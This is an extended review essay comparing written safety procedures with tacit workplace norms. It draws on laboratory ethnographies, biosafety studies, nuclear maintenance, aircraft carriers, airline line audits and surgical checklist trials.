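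In the hydrofluoric acid case, the senior scientist decided that the group was too large to manage the acid through members' knowledge of one another, so he concluded that nobody should bring it in any more. He could have written a detailed procedure for using it, but a ban was simpler and easier to check, because it only required seeing whether the acid was in the laboratory.

### Why routines diverge from rules

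Bruns (2009) proposed a related explanation in *Leveraging functionality in safety routines*, based on six months of fieldwork and interviews in a molecular biology laboratory. Bruns observed that safety regulations and training are meant to protect scientists from hazardous substances, while the scientists themselves worry about contaminating their experiments. Sometimes one action serves both purposes. When protecting people requires more than the actions that protect the experiment, the organization's aims receive lower priority.

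Several cases at Med Laboratory suggest that members followed safety practices when these also protected their experiments. One postdoctoral researcher sprayed her workspace with ethanol, mostly to keep her cells sterile, which also made it safer for the next user. Members rigorously followed the rule about cleaning exhaust hoods, and several said they were very worried about bacteria in their cells but not about bacteria making them ill. They left off their lab coats, which they thought did nothing for the experiment.

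The radioactivity log is a harder case. Evans and Silbey count it among the practices that protect experiments, because the unrecorded spill interrupted a colleague's work and could have contaminated it. But signing the log is an extra step that does little for the signer's own experiment, so on Bruns's account we might expect people to neglect it. Members of Med Laboratory nevertheless regarded it as imperative, largely because colleagues depended on it. Trust therefore seems to be a second motive that can lead people to follow a safety measure when scientific self-interest doesn't, though the person who caused the spill evidently felt this motive less than the others did.

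If Bruns is right, a safety officer who wants a new measure to last should attach it to a step that scientists already take for the sake of their results. That will not help with hazards that do not affect the experiment. A contaminated culture usually shows within days, so scientists soon learn whether their technique keeps cells clean. Small repeated exposures to a solvent may have no visible effect for years. Researchers can therefore be excellent judges of contamination risk with almost no practice at judging slower hazards to people, so their skill at the bench should not be treated as proof that they can protect people.

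### Expertise or drift

Evans and Silbey interpret the discretion at Med Laboratory as expertise, mainly because it followed a pattern. Members relaxed rules that mostly protected themselves, held firm on rules that protected everyone, and invented rules where the law had none. Experienced members also had more latitude, since the senior scientist held novices to the written rules. Members generally accepted the purpose of the regulations even when they ignored the wording; for example, they wore a coat when handling materials they thought dangerous.

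Evans and Silbey find that even symbolic compliance has some substance. One postdoctoral researcher used the annual inspection to teach his technician how to label and organize a bench. The senior scientist thought more frequent inspections, every three or six months, would keep the laboratory tidier, which suggests that he did not merely resent outside rules.

Some practices observed in the same fieldwork are hard to describe as expertise. Regulations prohibited mouth pipetting, or drawing liquid into a tube by sucking on it. Lab members left their mouth pipettes out during inspections because they reckoned that inspectors would not enforce the ban, a judgement that had nothing to do with risk. Evans and Silbey list using a mechanical device to draw animal blood as one of six discretionary practices.

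An experienced postdoctoral researcher dismissed the extra protective clothing for virus work as "a joke" and thought bleach mattered more. He was angry that colleagues put on the required layers, then carried tubes of virus to the other end of the laboratory and spun them in shared centrifuges, where they could spill. Centrifuge use is on the list of constant practices. His complaint suggests that the clothing rule may have made people feel safe and therefore less careful about the more dangerous step. It also suggests that the experts disagreed with each other, which weakens the idea that they shared a single judgement the written rules failed to capture.

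Drift is a change over time, but the study sorts practices into types without tracing how each one developed. To tell drift from expertise, a researcher would need to know whether the list of materials that called for a coat had shrunk over the years, and whether anyone had checked that the dropped materials were harmless. The members' explanations cannot settle this, because people in a drifting organization also have sensible reasons for each step. On the evidence so far, the expertise reading is persuasive for warnings and for the laboratory's own rules, where members could see a breach and cared about it. For mouth pipettes, unreported spills and protection of one's own body, drift explains the behaviour at least as well.

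### Keeping a university close to compliant

*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) shows how a practice spreads across a whole university, which the Med Laboratory study does not. From 2001 to 2007, Huising and Silbey worked with a team of ethnographers at "Eastern University" (a pseudonym), which had more than 500 laboratories. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had inspected the university for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations, although the university had no history of spills or toxic emissions. Both sides considered all the violations minor except one, the lack of uniform practices and a clear line of responsibility. To settle the matter, the university promised to build a management system for environment, health and safety.

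Specialists in radiation, chemicals and biosafety advised the laboratories directly until a new system made scientists responsible for compliance and gave departments a coordinator to inspect laboratories and help correct problems. The coordinators knew laboratory work but had no deep training in the hazards, and the documents they received were of little use. One checklist item asked whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", without defining appropriate storage or saying how long a bottle had to stand before it counted as not in use.

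When a coordinator asked a safety specialist how many feet of a corridor had to be clear, the specialist could not give a number. He judged each corridor by the building, the people in it and what they did there. This skill had worked while specialists visited the laboratories themselves, but it did not help a coordinator answer a nervous scientist over the telephone. A city inspector had recently emptied a building until he was satisfied with its corridors.

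In the most instructive case, a researcher asked what could go down the sink, and the coordinators got contradictory answers. Some scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified whatever they poured away, which one coordinator described as "alchemy in the basement". The coordinators pieced together the history by studying building plans and questioning specialists, scientists, facilities staff and a coordinator's spouse. One old building had once had a treatment plant, so the specialists had let its occupants pour away more than others could, but had never explained that the permission depended on the building. Some buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralized acid, but later renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists who moved to new premises kept their old habits and taught them to younger colleagues.

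According to the theory of self-enforcing agreements, turnover should weaken tacit norms because people who expect to leave care less about keeping them. At Eastern, movement between buildings instead spread a norm to places where it was unsafe. Nobody was cutting corners or working under unusual pressure. The habit had been correct where it started, but people passed it on without the condition that made it correct. A written instruction that named the building, or a specialist who gave reasons along with advice, would have made the mistake much less likely.

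The coordinators wanted one rule for the whole university. The specialists objected that no single rule could fit every laboratory, and that a cautious list would send more liquid than necessary to the waste contractor. The coordinators accepted both points but went ahead, because people across the university could learn and follow a single rule, even if it was stricter than ideal in some laboratories. A sticker above the sinks now listed 11 categories of substance that people could pour away, and everything else had to go into bottles. The coordinators planned to allow local exceptions, for instance where a hood had its own purifying drain.

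Huising and Silbey call this way of working relational regulation. Its aim is to keep practice within an acceptable band around the legal requirement, on the assumption that perfect conformity is impossible. The coordinators did it by:

- comparing the problems they met, mainly at weekly meetings;
- asking anyone who might know something, whatever that person's job title;
- combining the conflicting accounts into one picture of how people, buildings and departments depended on each other;
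- agreeing a workable rule that left room for local variation.

Their method resembles the cycle of monitoring and revising rules that Hale and Borys recommend, except that nobody at Eastern designed it. Huising and Silbey think it needs three conditions. Outside inspectors must be likely to return. Staff must have unscheduled time, which the coordinators had because their job description set only a few fixed duties. Managers must leave staff free to explore, which Huising and Silbey call "macromanagement".

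The EPA returned in the seventh year, declared the university compliant and lifted its order, while acknowledging that some rules were still not always followed perfectly. This is better outside confirmation than the Med Laboratory study offers, but it concerns only compliance, and Huising and Silbey do not report how much hazardous liquid went down the drains before and after the stickers. They also chose Eastern because its leaders were unusually committed and spent generously, so a typical university would probably do worse.

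The arrangement was also fragile. Senior administrators attributed some coordinators' excellent work to personal talent. They did not see the collaboration behind it, and the management system did not record or protect that collaboration. Several of the coordinators who never joined in left within months. The university had replaced the specialists' unwritten practices with a written system that depended on the coordinators' unwritten practices.

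### Biosafety levels 3 and 4

At Med Laboratory, members were most relaxed about rules that protected only their own bodies. That is tolerable where the main virus infects through broken skin, because a careless person mainly endangers himself. At biosafety levels 3 and 4, an infected worker may carry a disease out of the building, so the same attitude would endanger the public. It is hard to establish whether staff there share this attitude, because most of the evidence is what they say about their work. Outsiders need clearance to enter, and the biosafety officer writing in Issues in Science and Technology reports that some officers refuse to share sensitive knowledge even with others in the profession, for fear of looking negligent or losing their jobs.

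The most useful study of level 3 work comes from the British regulator. The Health and Safety Executive's *Human factors that lead to non-compliance with standard operating procedures* reports that the regulator commissioned the research because inspectors investigating incidents in these laboratories often found that staff had not followed written procedures and that organizations had failed to learn from earlier events. Baldwin and Paton (2012) summarize the results in *The Strategy for Regulating Biological Agents in Great Britain*. In 2011, specialists held group discussions with 35 staff at six establishments, half of them research laboratories and half diagnostic ones. Each group discussed up to three scenarios based on reported incidents.

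In one scenario, a worker was spinning plates of cells infected with a genetically modified form of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a disease people can catch by breathing in the bacteria. The centrifuge made an odd noise and would not stop, so the worker switched it off at the mains and opened the lid at once. One plate had come loose and was empty. Three people may have breathed in the bacteria. The worker had not used the sealed containers specified in the risk assessment, had not waited for airborne droplets to settle as the laboratory's code of practice required, and had involved colleagues.

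Staff said that their written procedures were mostly up to date, practical and pitched at the right level of detail. They usually attributed departures from them to circumstances, above all time pressure, heavy workloads and understaffing, followed by weak training and supervision and a lack of space or equipment. Less often they mentioned complacency, impractical procedures or the exploratory nature of research. These accounts have little in common with those at Med Laboratory, where members described their departures as better judgement. They fit the prediction that production pressure erodes safe practice, and suggest that good written procedures alone don't prevent this.

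Differences in method may explain part of the contrast. People talking to specialists who work for their regulator have reason to praise the procedures and blame the workload, while scientists explaining themselves to a friendly apprentice have reason to stress their expertise. The scenarios also came from incidents, so the discussions concerned departures from procedure that had ended badly. An observer who spent a year in a level 3 laboratory might see many harmless departures, or might find that staff seldom used procedures they called practical.

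The biosafety officer's account suggests what written and tacit safeguards each contribute at level 3. In December 2009 a woman in New Hampshire fell ill with anthrax, and the authorities asked the university to check that nobody had taken any from its laboratory. The officer and the campus veterinarian were on edge, but following a tightly prescribed routine for protective clothing, keys, logbook and cabinet steadied them as they counted every vial. The source of her infection turned out to be untreated animal hide on imported drums. Keeping the laboratory running depended more on what the officer had learned from talking to people, such as which motors needed emergency power to keep the air pressure below that outside. During an ice storm that cut power for a week, the officer telephoned grocery stores for dry ice to keep the anthrax and plague samples frozen.

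The published evidence on biosafety level 4 laboratories is mostly argument by people who work in them. One such article, *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* (*Emerging Infectious Diseases*, 2009), describes rigorous written procedures that outside experts review and laboratory leaders strictly enforce. It claims that these laboratories had gone more than 30 years without a clinical infection. That cannot be true worldwide, because a Russian scientist died in 2004 after pricking herself with a needle contaminated with Ebola virus.

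Scientists in Level 4 laboratories accept many written rules, but they have opposed a proposal to require at least two people in the laboratory at all times. Officials considered the requirement after investigators linked a laboratory worker to the anthrax letters of 2001. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* (2013) reports that American and European scientists strongly opposed it because it would apply regardless of the procedure under way. The paper criticizes authorities for not always basing such rules on documented evidence that they work, and calls for rules that scientists and biosafety officers develop from experience. The criticism is fair, but the scientists offer little evidence for their own preference either.

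A 2026 survey of European laboratories that work on prions, the infectious proteins that cause mad cow disease, found no consistent link between a laboratory's biosafety level and its compliance (*State of the art in biosafety at the European National Reference Laboratories*).

### How far the findings reach

These studies cover only two laboratories, one observed by Evans and Silbey and the other by Bruns, and one university, observed by Huising and Silbey. They are not fully independent, because Silbey co-wrote two of the three and Evans assisted on the Eastern study. The pseudonyms also leave it unclear whether Med Laboratory belonged to Eastern. Silbey's *Why do biologists and chemists do safety differently?* describes distinctive ways in which the two groups respond to the same kinds of inspection and training, so what holds for a stem-cell laboratory may not hold for a chemistry one.

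More recent fieldwork at level 2 supports part of the picture. *Here's the sign* recounts how the social scientist Dori Beeler joined a molecular biology laboratory and found herself refilling boxes of pipette tips. The task needs no scientific knowledge, everyone depends on it and nobody enjoys it, so empty boxes pile up. Shared trust was not enough to get this dull communal chore done there, and many safety tasks are similar.

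None of the three ethnographies measured accidents or exposures, and this is their largest gap. They can show which rules people follow and why, but not whether Med Laboratory was safer or more dangerous than a laboratory where everyone wore a coat. The gap extends well beyond ethnography. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) worked on what they believe was the first biosafety risk assessment to consider comprehensively how likely people are to make different kinds of error. They describe the missing data as "large and stunning gaps" and argue that relatively simple experiments could fill many of them.

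*Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations* describes the first large-scale attempt to measure these errors, using a substance called GloGerm to reveal where liquid had spilled. In clinical laboratories in Brazil, Jordan and Tunisia, the researchers slipped dummy samples into the normal flow of work, and staff handled them like any others. At the end of the shift, the researchers examined the surfaces for contamination. They also ran experiments with volunteers in training laboratories at two American universities. The hidden samples are more valuable, because people who know that someone is counting their spills are likely to take more care. The same method could test the belief of one Med Laboratory technician's mentor that coats make people clumsy. Researchers would only have to compare spills by people with and without coats doing the same task with the same tubes.

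## Fieldwork in nuclear plants, aviation and industry

Researchers can measure departures from written procedures, and any harm they cause, more easily in nuclear plants, cockpits and chemical works than in laboratories. Workers in those industries repeat the same jobs, so an observer can compare each job with its instructions.

### Rewriting a procedure or working round it

The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier studied maintenance at four nuclear power plants in France and the United States. She focused on scheduled outages, when staff refuel and repair the plant and carry out legally required tests. Hundreds of jobs have to fit a tight timetable, and managers try to limit both radiation doses and costs.

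Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, compares two plants, A1 and A2, that she studied in 1992 and 1993. Both required "verbatim compliance" with detailed written procedures, although staff knew that the procedures were incomplete and sometimes wrong. Following them blindly was risky, but so was ignoring them, since they were also the best guide to an unusual job. The plants handled the problem differently:

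| | Plant A1 | Plant A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who rewrites a faulty procedure | On-site engineers, at the foreman's request | The foreman, with the crew |
| Who checks the change | Foreman and engineer both sign it | A committee of senior managers, beforehand if the equipment matters for safety |
| Preparation for an outage | 18 months, with the plan frozen four months ahead | An overall plan by a small team |
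| Who inspects the work | Mostly outside contractors, who also advise crews | Technicians who volunteer for a week at a time |

A1 had as many of these engineers as foremen, and during an outage they worked in the foremen's offices, so a crew usually got its change quickly. A2's committee met every morning and could meet at any other time if a job was stuck. Bourrier observed its discussions and noticed that the managers cared less about the technical details of a change than about how the foreman and crew had decided they needed it. A mechanic at A2 said that anyone who failed to follow a procedure was "in big trouble", so the crew usually had to get the procedure changed.

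At the first French plant Bourrier studied, managers acknowledged workers' skill only tacitly, for example by leaving gaps in the procedures. Workers quietly filled these gaps as they went along, which let them show competence and keep some independence. Bourrier nonetheless describes the plant's safety record as impressive.

A2's managers wanted fast approvals because they expected crews to find their own way round a procedure if waiting put the schedule at risk. A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Suppose that each hour of waiting costs a crew c, that approval takes T hours, and that the crew expects a quiet adjustment to cost P, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The crew asks for a change if

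cT ≤ P.

Managers can use stricter discipline to raise the expected penalty for departing from a procedure, or they can shorten the wait for a requested change to it. Stricter discipline also gives people more reason to hide what they do, which makes them harder to catch and lowers the expected penalty again. A shorter wait doesn't have this side effect, and every request leaves a corrected procedure for the next crew.

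Slow correction also increases the number of faulty procedures in use. If crews report faults at a steady rate, the average number awaiting correction is that rate multiplied by the average correction time. For example, if crews report ten faults a week (an invented figure), a plant that corrects each one within a day has one or two awaiting correction at any time. A plant that takes six months has about 260, which gives its workers good reason to distrust all its procedures. Where workers adjust without reporting faults, the faults stay in the text indefinitely.

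The French workers also gained standing by filling the gap, and faster approvals would not have removed that motive. Bourrier did not count deviations or compare accident figures, and she regarded all three plants as highly reliable. Her comparison supports the claim that quick revision lets people follow written procedures, but it does not show that following them made the American plants safer than the French one.

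Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, adds a fifth plant and reports that informal adjustments were frequent at some plants and minimal at others, depending on how each organized its work. This weakens Hollnagel's argument that nobody can prescribe work precisely. He may be right that no one can write a complete procedure beforehand, but the American plants completed theirs during the job.

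The Dutch air force squadron had no comparable route for improving its rules. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues found that even among the ten home-made routines that broke no rule, only one spread to other units, a briefing that explained when personnel may use force. The others probably stayed local because collecting such improvements was nobody's job. Fear of punishment is a poor explanation, since these routines were within the rules.

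In *Aligning work-as-imagined and work-as-done using FRAM on a hospital ward*, Tresfon, Brunsveld-Reinders and colleagues (2022) studied a 38-bed neurological ward in the Netherlands. They compared the protocol for physically restraining patients with what nurses did, then wrote a new working method with the nurses. A working group on the ward carried it on.

### Who decides on an aircraft carrier

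Maintenance crews can usually wait for an engineer or a committee, but people on an aircraft carrier's flight deck often have no time to consult anyone.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, followed two American aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific. This was part of the fieldwork behind high-reliability theory. According to Bourrier, the researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time over three years, split up among the deck, the bridge and the tower, and wrote up their notes every few hours when the pace allowed.

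A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations the researchers saw something closer to a group of colleagues. Officers from different units settled the next day's flying by arguing in person and by telephone, and seldom needed an order from above. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking permission. Superiors might criticize a needless halt afterwards, but they did not punish it, and they often praised a justified one in public. Officers learned the details of many tasks from senior enlisted specialists whom they outranked. Bourrier adds, from Rochlin's later work, that when events moved fast the crew relied on informal networks alongside the chain of command. These networks were unwritten, but the crew rehearsed them extensively.

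Formal rank still mattered. Rochlin and colleagues write that it helped the informal processes run smoothly because everyone's position was settled, so people had less reason to hoard information or undermine one another.

Carrier crews also habitually checked one another's work. Steel cables catch each landing aircraft, and crews have to set the four engines connected to the cables for its weight. Too low a setting can let the aircraft roll off the deck, and too high a setting can tear out its hook. As many as a dozen people listened to the settings over the radio. The talk sounded like chatter to newcomers, but experienced listeners were waiting for anything that did not fit the routine. The Enterprise had completed 250,000 such landings, with about a million settings, and had no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew estimated that six or seven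 serious errors had occurred in the entire American fleet over 20 years.

Aircraft carriers kept their tacit norms despite high turnover, which does not fit well with the prediction that turnover damages such norms. Almost the whole crew changed every 40 months or so, or about 30% in a typical year, which is close to the rate at Med Laboratory. Rochlin and colleagues attribute the norms' survival to long-serving petty officers who moved between similar ships, officers who had served on other carriers, and continuous training. Nearly everyone on board was teaching one job while learning another. New arrivals also kept questioning old habits, which the researchers thought protected the ship from complacency. The norms therefore depended on extensive teaching, and they suffered when the Navy cut back on it. After one ship lost two weeks of preparation, the researchers judged the risks to people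 and equipment "visibly higher".

That judgement is the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison, but it concerns one ship and includes no accident counts. The researchers had chosen organizations they already believed to be reliable, so they could not check whether less reliable ones had the same habits. Perrow accused them of getting too close to their hosts. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that flight operations are only part of what a carrier does, and that the units studied did not necessarily represent the whole organization.

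### Counting departures in the cockpit

Airlines have much better data. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Texas put trained observers on 480 routine Delta Air Lines flights to see whether pilots used what they had learned in training. The method became the Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA. *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) describes its central condition, that no crew can be punished for anything an observer sees.

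*Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes how these audits work. Most observers are active pilots from the same airline. They sit in the cockpit's spare seat, record the problems the crew meets and the errors it makes, and speak up only if the flight is in serious and immediate danger. Crews may turn an observer away. Without these guarantees, the FAA expects "angel" performance, in which pilots follow procedures strictly because someone is watching.

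*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports results presented by James Klinect from more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. Klinect runs the company that collects the data. Observers recorded at least one deliberate breach of procedure on 49% of flights. Common examples were skipping altitude callouts and running through a checklist from memory. Flights averaged 2.1 unintentional errors with no deliberate breach, 3.9 with one, and 7.5 with two or more. All three groups faced about the same number of outside difficulties, such as storms or awkward instructions from air traffic control, so harder flights do not explain the difference.

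The way observers identified intent may explain some of the link between deliberate rule-breaking and other errors. Sometimes pilots openly discussed breaking a rule, but in other cases observers inferred intent from repetition. A crew that missed the same callout four or five times was recorded as making one deliberate breach. Some crews in the rule-breaking group may therefore have just been forgetful, and forgetful crews make other errors too. Even among crews who broke rules on purpose, carelessness may have caused both the breaches and the errors. If so, many of their other errors would remain even if they had to recite every checklist.

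One of Klinect's cases suggests how a breach can itself cause trouble. Air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to hold 160 knots on the approach. The captain, who wanted the aircraft stable by 1,500 feet for safety, decided to ignore the instruction, overruled the first officer's offer to comply, and never told the controller. The controller was therefore managing traffic on a false assumption about the aircraft's speed. By contrast, the listeners on the aircraft carriers could catch errors because they knew what everyone else was supposed to be doing.

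The audits also provide the figure that Dekker found missing from studies of accidents, namely how often crews deviate on flights that end safely. Deliberate breaches occur on about half of all flights, so finding one before a crash does little to distinguish that flight from others. Klinect also gives figures for unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is, for example, too fast or off the correct path shortly before landing. Crews are normally supposed to abandon such a landing. They did so in 3% of cases, landed uneventfully in 87%, and landed long, short or well off the centreline in 10%. Crews that carried on thus landed uneventfully about nine times in ten, and each uneventful landing makes the rule look less necessary, which encourages the normalization of deviance.

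At some airlines, fewer than 1% of approaches were unstable, compared with 4% overall. Those airlines typically had a written rule that crews must have the aircraft stable by 1,500 feet, earlier than the audit's definition required. They also talked with pilots who had flown an unstable approach to find out what had happened. The figures can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the conversations.

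Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, found at least one breach of procedure on 40% of 700 US Air Mobility Command flights between 2019 and 2023, and they propose treating deliberate breaches as a sign of a flawed process. The FAA's rule of thumb is that if 5% of crews make a particular error, the crews may be at fault, but if 50% make it, the procedure probably is. The FAA also warns of "false expertise", a shortcut that experienced pilots trust although it rests on a mistaken idea of what is safe. Such a shortcut could be as popular as a good one, so an airline can use the percentage to decide what to investigate, but not to conclude that the procedure is at fault. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, IranAir's first audit found crew errors on 94% of 132 flights, and the airline then changed some of its standard procedures.

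### Telling harmless departures from dangerous ones

Most companies have no observers and rely on what people tell them. For *The realities of procedure deviance* (2024), Mendoza, Liu and colleagues interviewed 26 workers who used procedures every day at one chemical site in the southern United States, and 13 administrators at several sites of the same company. The workers said they deviated 30.8% of the time on average, while the administrators put the figure at 19.8%. Answers in both groups ranged from 0% to 90%, and with so few people the difference between the averages could be due to chance. A more informative result is that the three administrators who relied on internal error reports, which seldom include deviations that end well, gave an average of 5%.

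The two groups also explained departures differently. Five administrators but no workers mentioned unintentional mistakes. Seven workers but no administrators said their coworkers influenced how they deviated, as when regular partners settled into a shared routine. Twelve workers said they departed more often from procedures for frequent tasks, because they knew a better way, and 14 said they departed less often on rare tasks, where they were less sure of themselves. These are self-reports from one company, and Mendoza and colleagues recommend following workers on the job to find the true rate of departures.

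Ashraf, Jei and colleagues, in *Performance Analysis Technique*, offer a way to observe how workers follow a procedure and to judge their departures from it. In a simulator of an offshore oil platform, workers wore cameras on their hard hats while flushing a column, a 16-step job to confirm that the fluid level in a vessel is displayed correctly. Four researchers coded the recordings, marking whether a worker had skipped a step, done it out of order or done it wrongly. They then assessed how each departure affected the purpose of that part of the job and, in turn, the safety of the whole system.

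In one recorded departure from procedure, a worker closed two valves in the reverse order. The column was still sealed off, so Ashraf and colleagues suggest rewriting the procedure to allow either order, if that is safe in other situations. The worker also opened a vent valve quickly, although the procedure required opening it slowly. This still released the gas, but a sudden release could injure someone or damage equipment. For this departure they recommend training, clearer wording or a device that prevents fast opening. The job ended without incident, so its outcome did not show that the second departure was dangerous and the first was not.

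The demonstration covers a single task in a simulator, and the method depends on analysts who know the reason for each step. Experts on oil separation could explain why the valve has to open slowly, but few people could explain every step in a new virus protocol.

### Repetition and research

An airline can observe at least 50 flights on each type of aircraft, as the FAA advises, and see which errors most crews share. In a laboratory, three people may run a protocol a dozen times before the project moves on. If two of them skip a step, that is almost no evidence about whether the step is pointless. The chemical workers followed written procedures most closely on rare jobs, which is sensible if somebody has tested the procedure. In research, a rare job may be one that nobody has done before, so people rely most on the instructions that have been corrected least.

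Much laboratory work is repetitive, however. Staff in a level 3 laboratory routinely load centrifuges, sterilize waste and put on protective clothing, and they could refine these procedures much as A1 and A2 refined theirs. Recording the work with head cameras would also show whether the missing sealed containers in the British tularaemia scenario were an exception or the custom. The main obstacle is the cost of staff. A1 had a planning centre of almost 100 people in addition to its engineers. The coordinators at Eastern University did similar work with far fewer staff, but they compared problems mainly at weekly meetings, which is a long wait for a scientist working with living cells.

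Some of these workplaces' practices would suit even a one-off experiment. A laboratory can give its newest member the right to stop anyone's work, as long as senior staff never punish a mistaken stop. A safety committee can also copy A2's managers and examine how a researcher concluded that a protocol needed changing, including what went wrong, whom the researcher consulted, and what the new version might make worse. Answering those questions doesn't require a long record of past runs. But the committee has to respond within a day or so, or researchers will be tempted to do what the French maintenance workers did.

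Mutual monitoring will be harder to transfer, because colleagues can't notice a mistake in an experiment that only one person understands. Sailors could catch a wrong setting by ear because many of them knew the right one, and members of Med Laboratory noticed a missing virus announcement for the same reason.

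## Experiments on checklists, monitoring and inspections

No published trial appears to have compared tacit norms with written procedures in a research laboratory. Such a trial would be hard to run because an experimenter cannot introduce a tacit norm on a randomly chosen date, as they could a written procedure.

The closest laboratory study, *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program*, compares survey answers from laboratory staff in 22 countries before and after a biosafety course. Among the 27 respondents whose laboratories set up a safety committee after the course, the share of positive answers about safety practices rose from 27% to 82%. Among the nine whose laboratories never had a committee, it rose from 30% to 63%. Laboratories that form a committee probably differ in other ways too, and people who have just taken a course know which answers are expected.

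Researchers have run better experiments in hospitals. Hospital staff, like scientists, are highly trained and often trust their own judgement over a form. Hospitals also have enough bad outcomes to count, unlike most laboratories.

### One surgical checklist, different results

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item surgical safety checklist. Staff go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others require everyone to give their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses to discuss what could go wrong. The checklist is therefore a written procedure meant to create a habit of speaking up, like Med Laboratory's virus procedure.

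In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from a large teaching hospital in Toronto to a district hospital in Tanzania with three operating rooms. They recorded outcomes for consecutive patients before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. They also told local investigators where their hospitals fell short, supplied a training video and visited every site.

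From July 2010 Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after adoption. The ministry did not require formal team training, although nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme.

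*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) is the only randomized trial of the three. It took place in two Norwegian hospitals and used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group starts without the new measure and the groups adopt it one after another in random order. The groups were five surgical specialties. Each served as its own comparison, and the staggered dates helped the researchers separate the checklist's effect from general changes over time.

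| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 2,212 and 3,083 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% | 1.6% to 1.0% |
| Clear fall in complications? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear fall in deaths? | Yes | No | No |

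The changes can be compared across columns, but the levels cannot, because the researchers counted complications differently. The Ontario data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which allows for a modest benefit but not a near-halving like the one in the eight hospitals.

Ontario's smaller improvement wasn't simply because its patients had less to gain, although three-fifths of the operations were day surgery and a fifth were on eyes. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, about the same as in the eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58%.

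Another possibility is that the eight-hospital study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the room, but this only partly rules out a Hawthorne effect, since teams without an observer still knew about the study.

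The Norwegian trial addresses some of these doubts but has its own weaknesses. It had only five groups, so one specialty's good year could matter a lot, and the researchers analysed the operations as if they were independent. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the total before the checklist and 55% of those in which staff used all of it. After adjustment for specialty and patients' health, the odds of a complication were still roughly twice as high without the checklist. The trial makes it likely that a checklist can prevent complications in a well-run hospital. Its evidence on deaths is weak, because the fall in deaths came almost entirely from the smaller hospital.

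Clinicians who favoured the checklist criticized the Ontario study's methods in an article published by Longwoods and feared that its publication would harm patients. The group included someone who had helped introduce the checklist in every Canadian province. Their fear is reasonable if hospitals took the result as a reason to drop the checklist. Urbach and colleagues tested only whether a province could improve surgery within six months by making hospitals report that they used one.

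### Which items did the work

Results from individual hospitals in the 2009 study suggest that the checklist worked in more than one way. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The written item on antibiotics plausibly caused these improvements directly. Three hospitals had to move the antibiotics from the ward to the operating room to comply, so the checklist also led managers to fix a faulty arrangement.

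At a hospital in a rich country, staff carried out all six of the steps that the researchers measured for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The measured steps cannot explain the drop. The introductions and briefings might, but the researchers could not measure how well teams carried them out. The drop could also reflect a trend unrelated to the checklist.

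In a follow-up to the Norwegian trial, *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) found that surgical infections halved, from 7.4% to 3.6%, when staff used all three parts of the list. Antibiotics before the first cut became more common by about 9 percentage points, and warming blankets by 7. If the additional patients who received these were at average risk, preventing every infection among them would have cut the infection rate by only about a sixth. Something else was helping, and better teamwork is the usual explanation. Yet when Haugen and colleagues surveyed safety culture in the operating rooms alongside the trial, they did not find the improvement they expected. Teams did report that the list helped them handle complex situations, and the researchers noticed people pausing and introducing themselves.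 They suggest that changes in behaviour may come before changes in culture. If so, a written procedure can start a tacit norm, but nobody followed these teams for long enough to find out.

### A ticked list and a completed one

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the first months of public reporting and in at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in an editorial that The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

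There is good reason to doubt records of checklist completion. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada. Several said that staff marked the list as complete when it was not. An Ontario surgeon said nurses tended to tick it because otherwise a manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead. Others described surgeons who were out of the room or rolling their eyes. Only 51 of the 913 people invited took part, so people with a grievance may be overrepresented.

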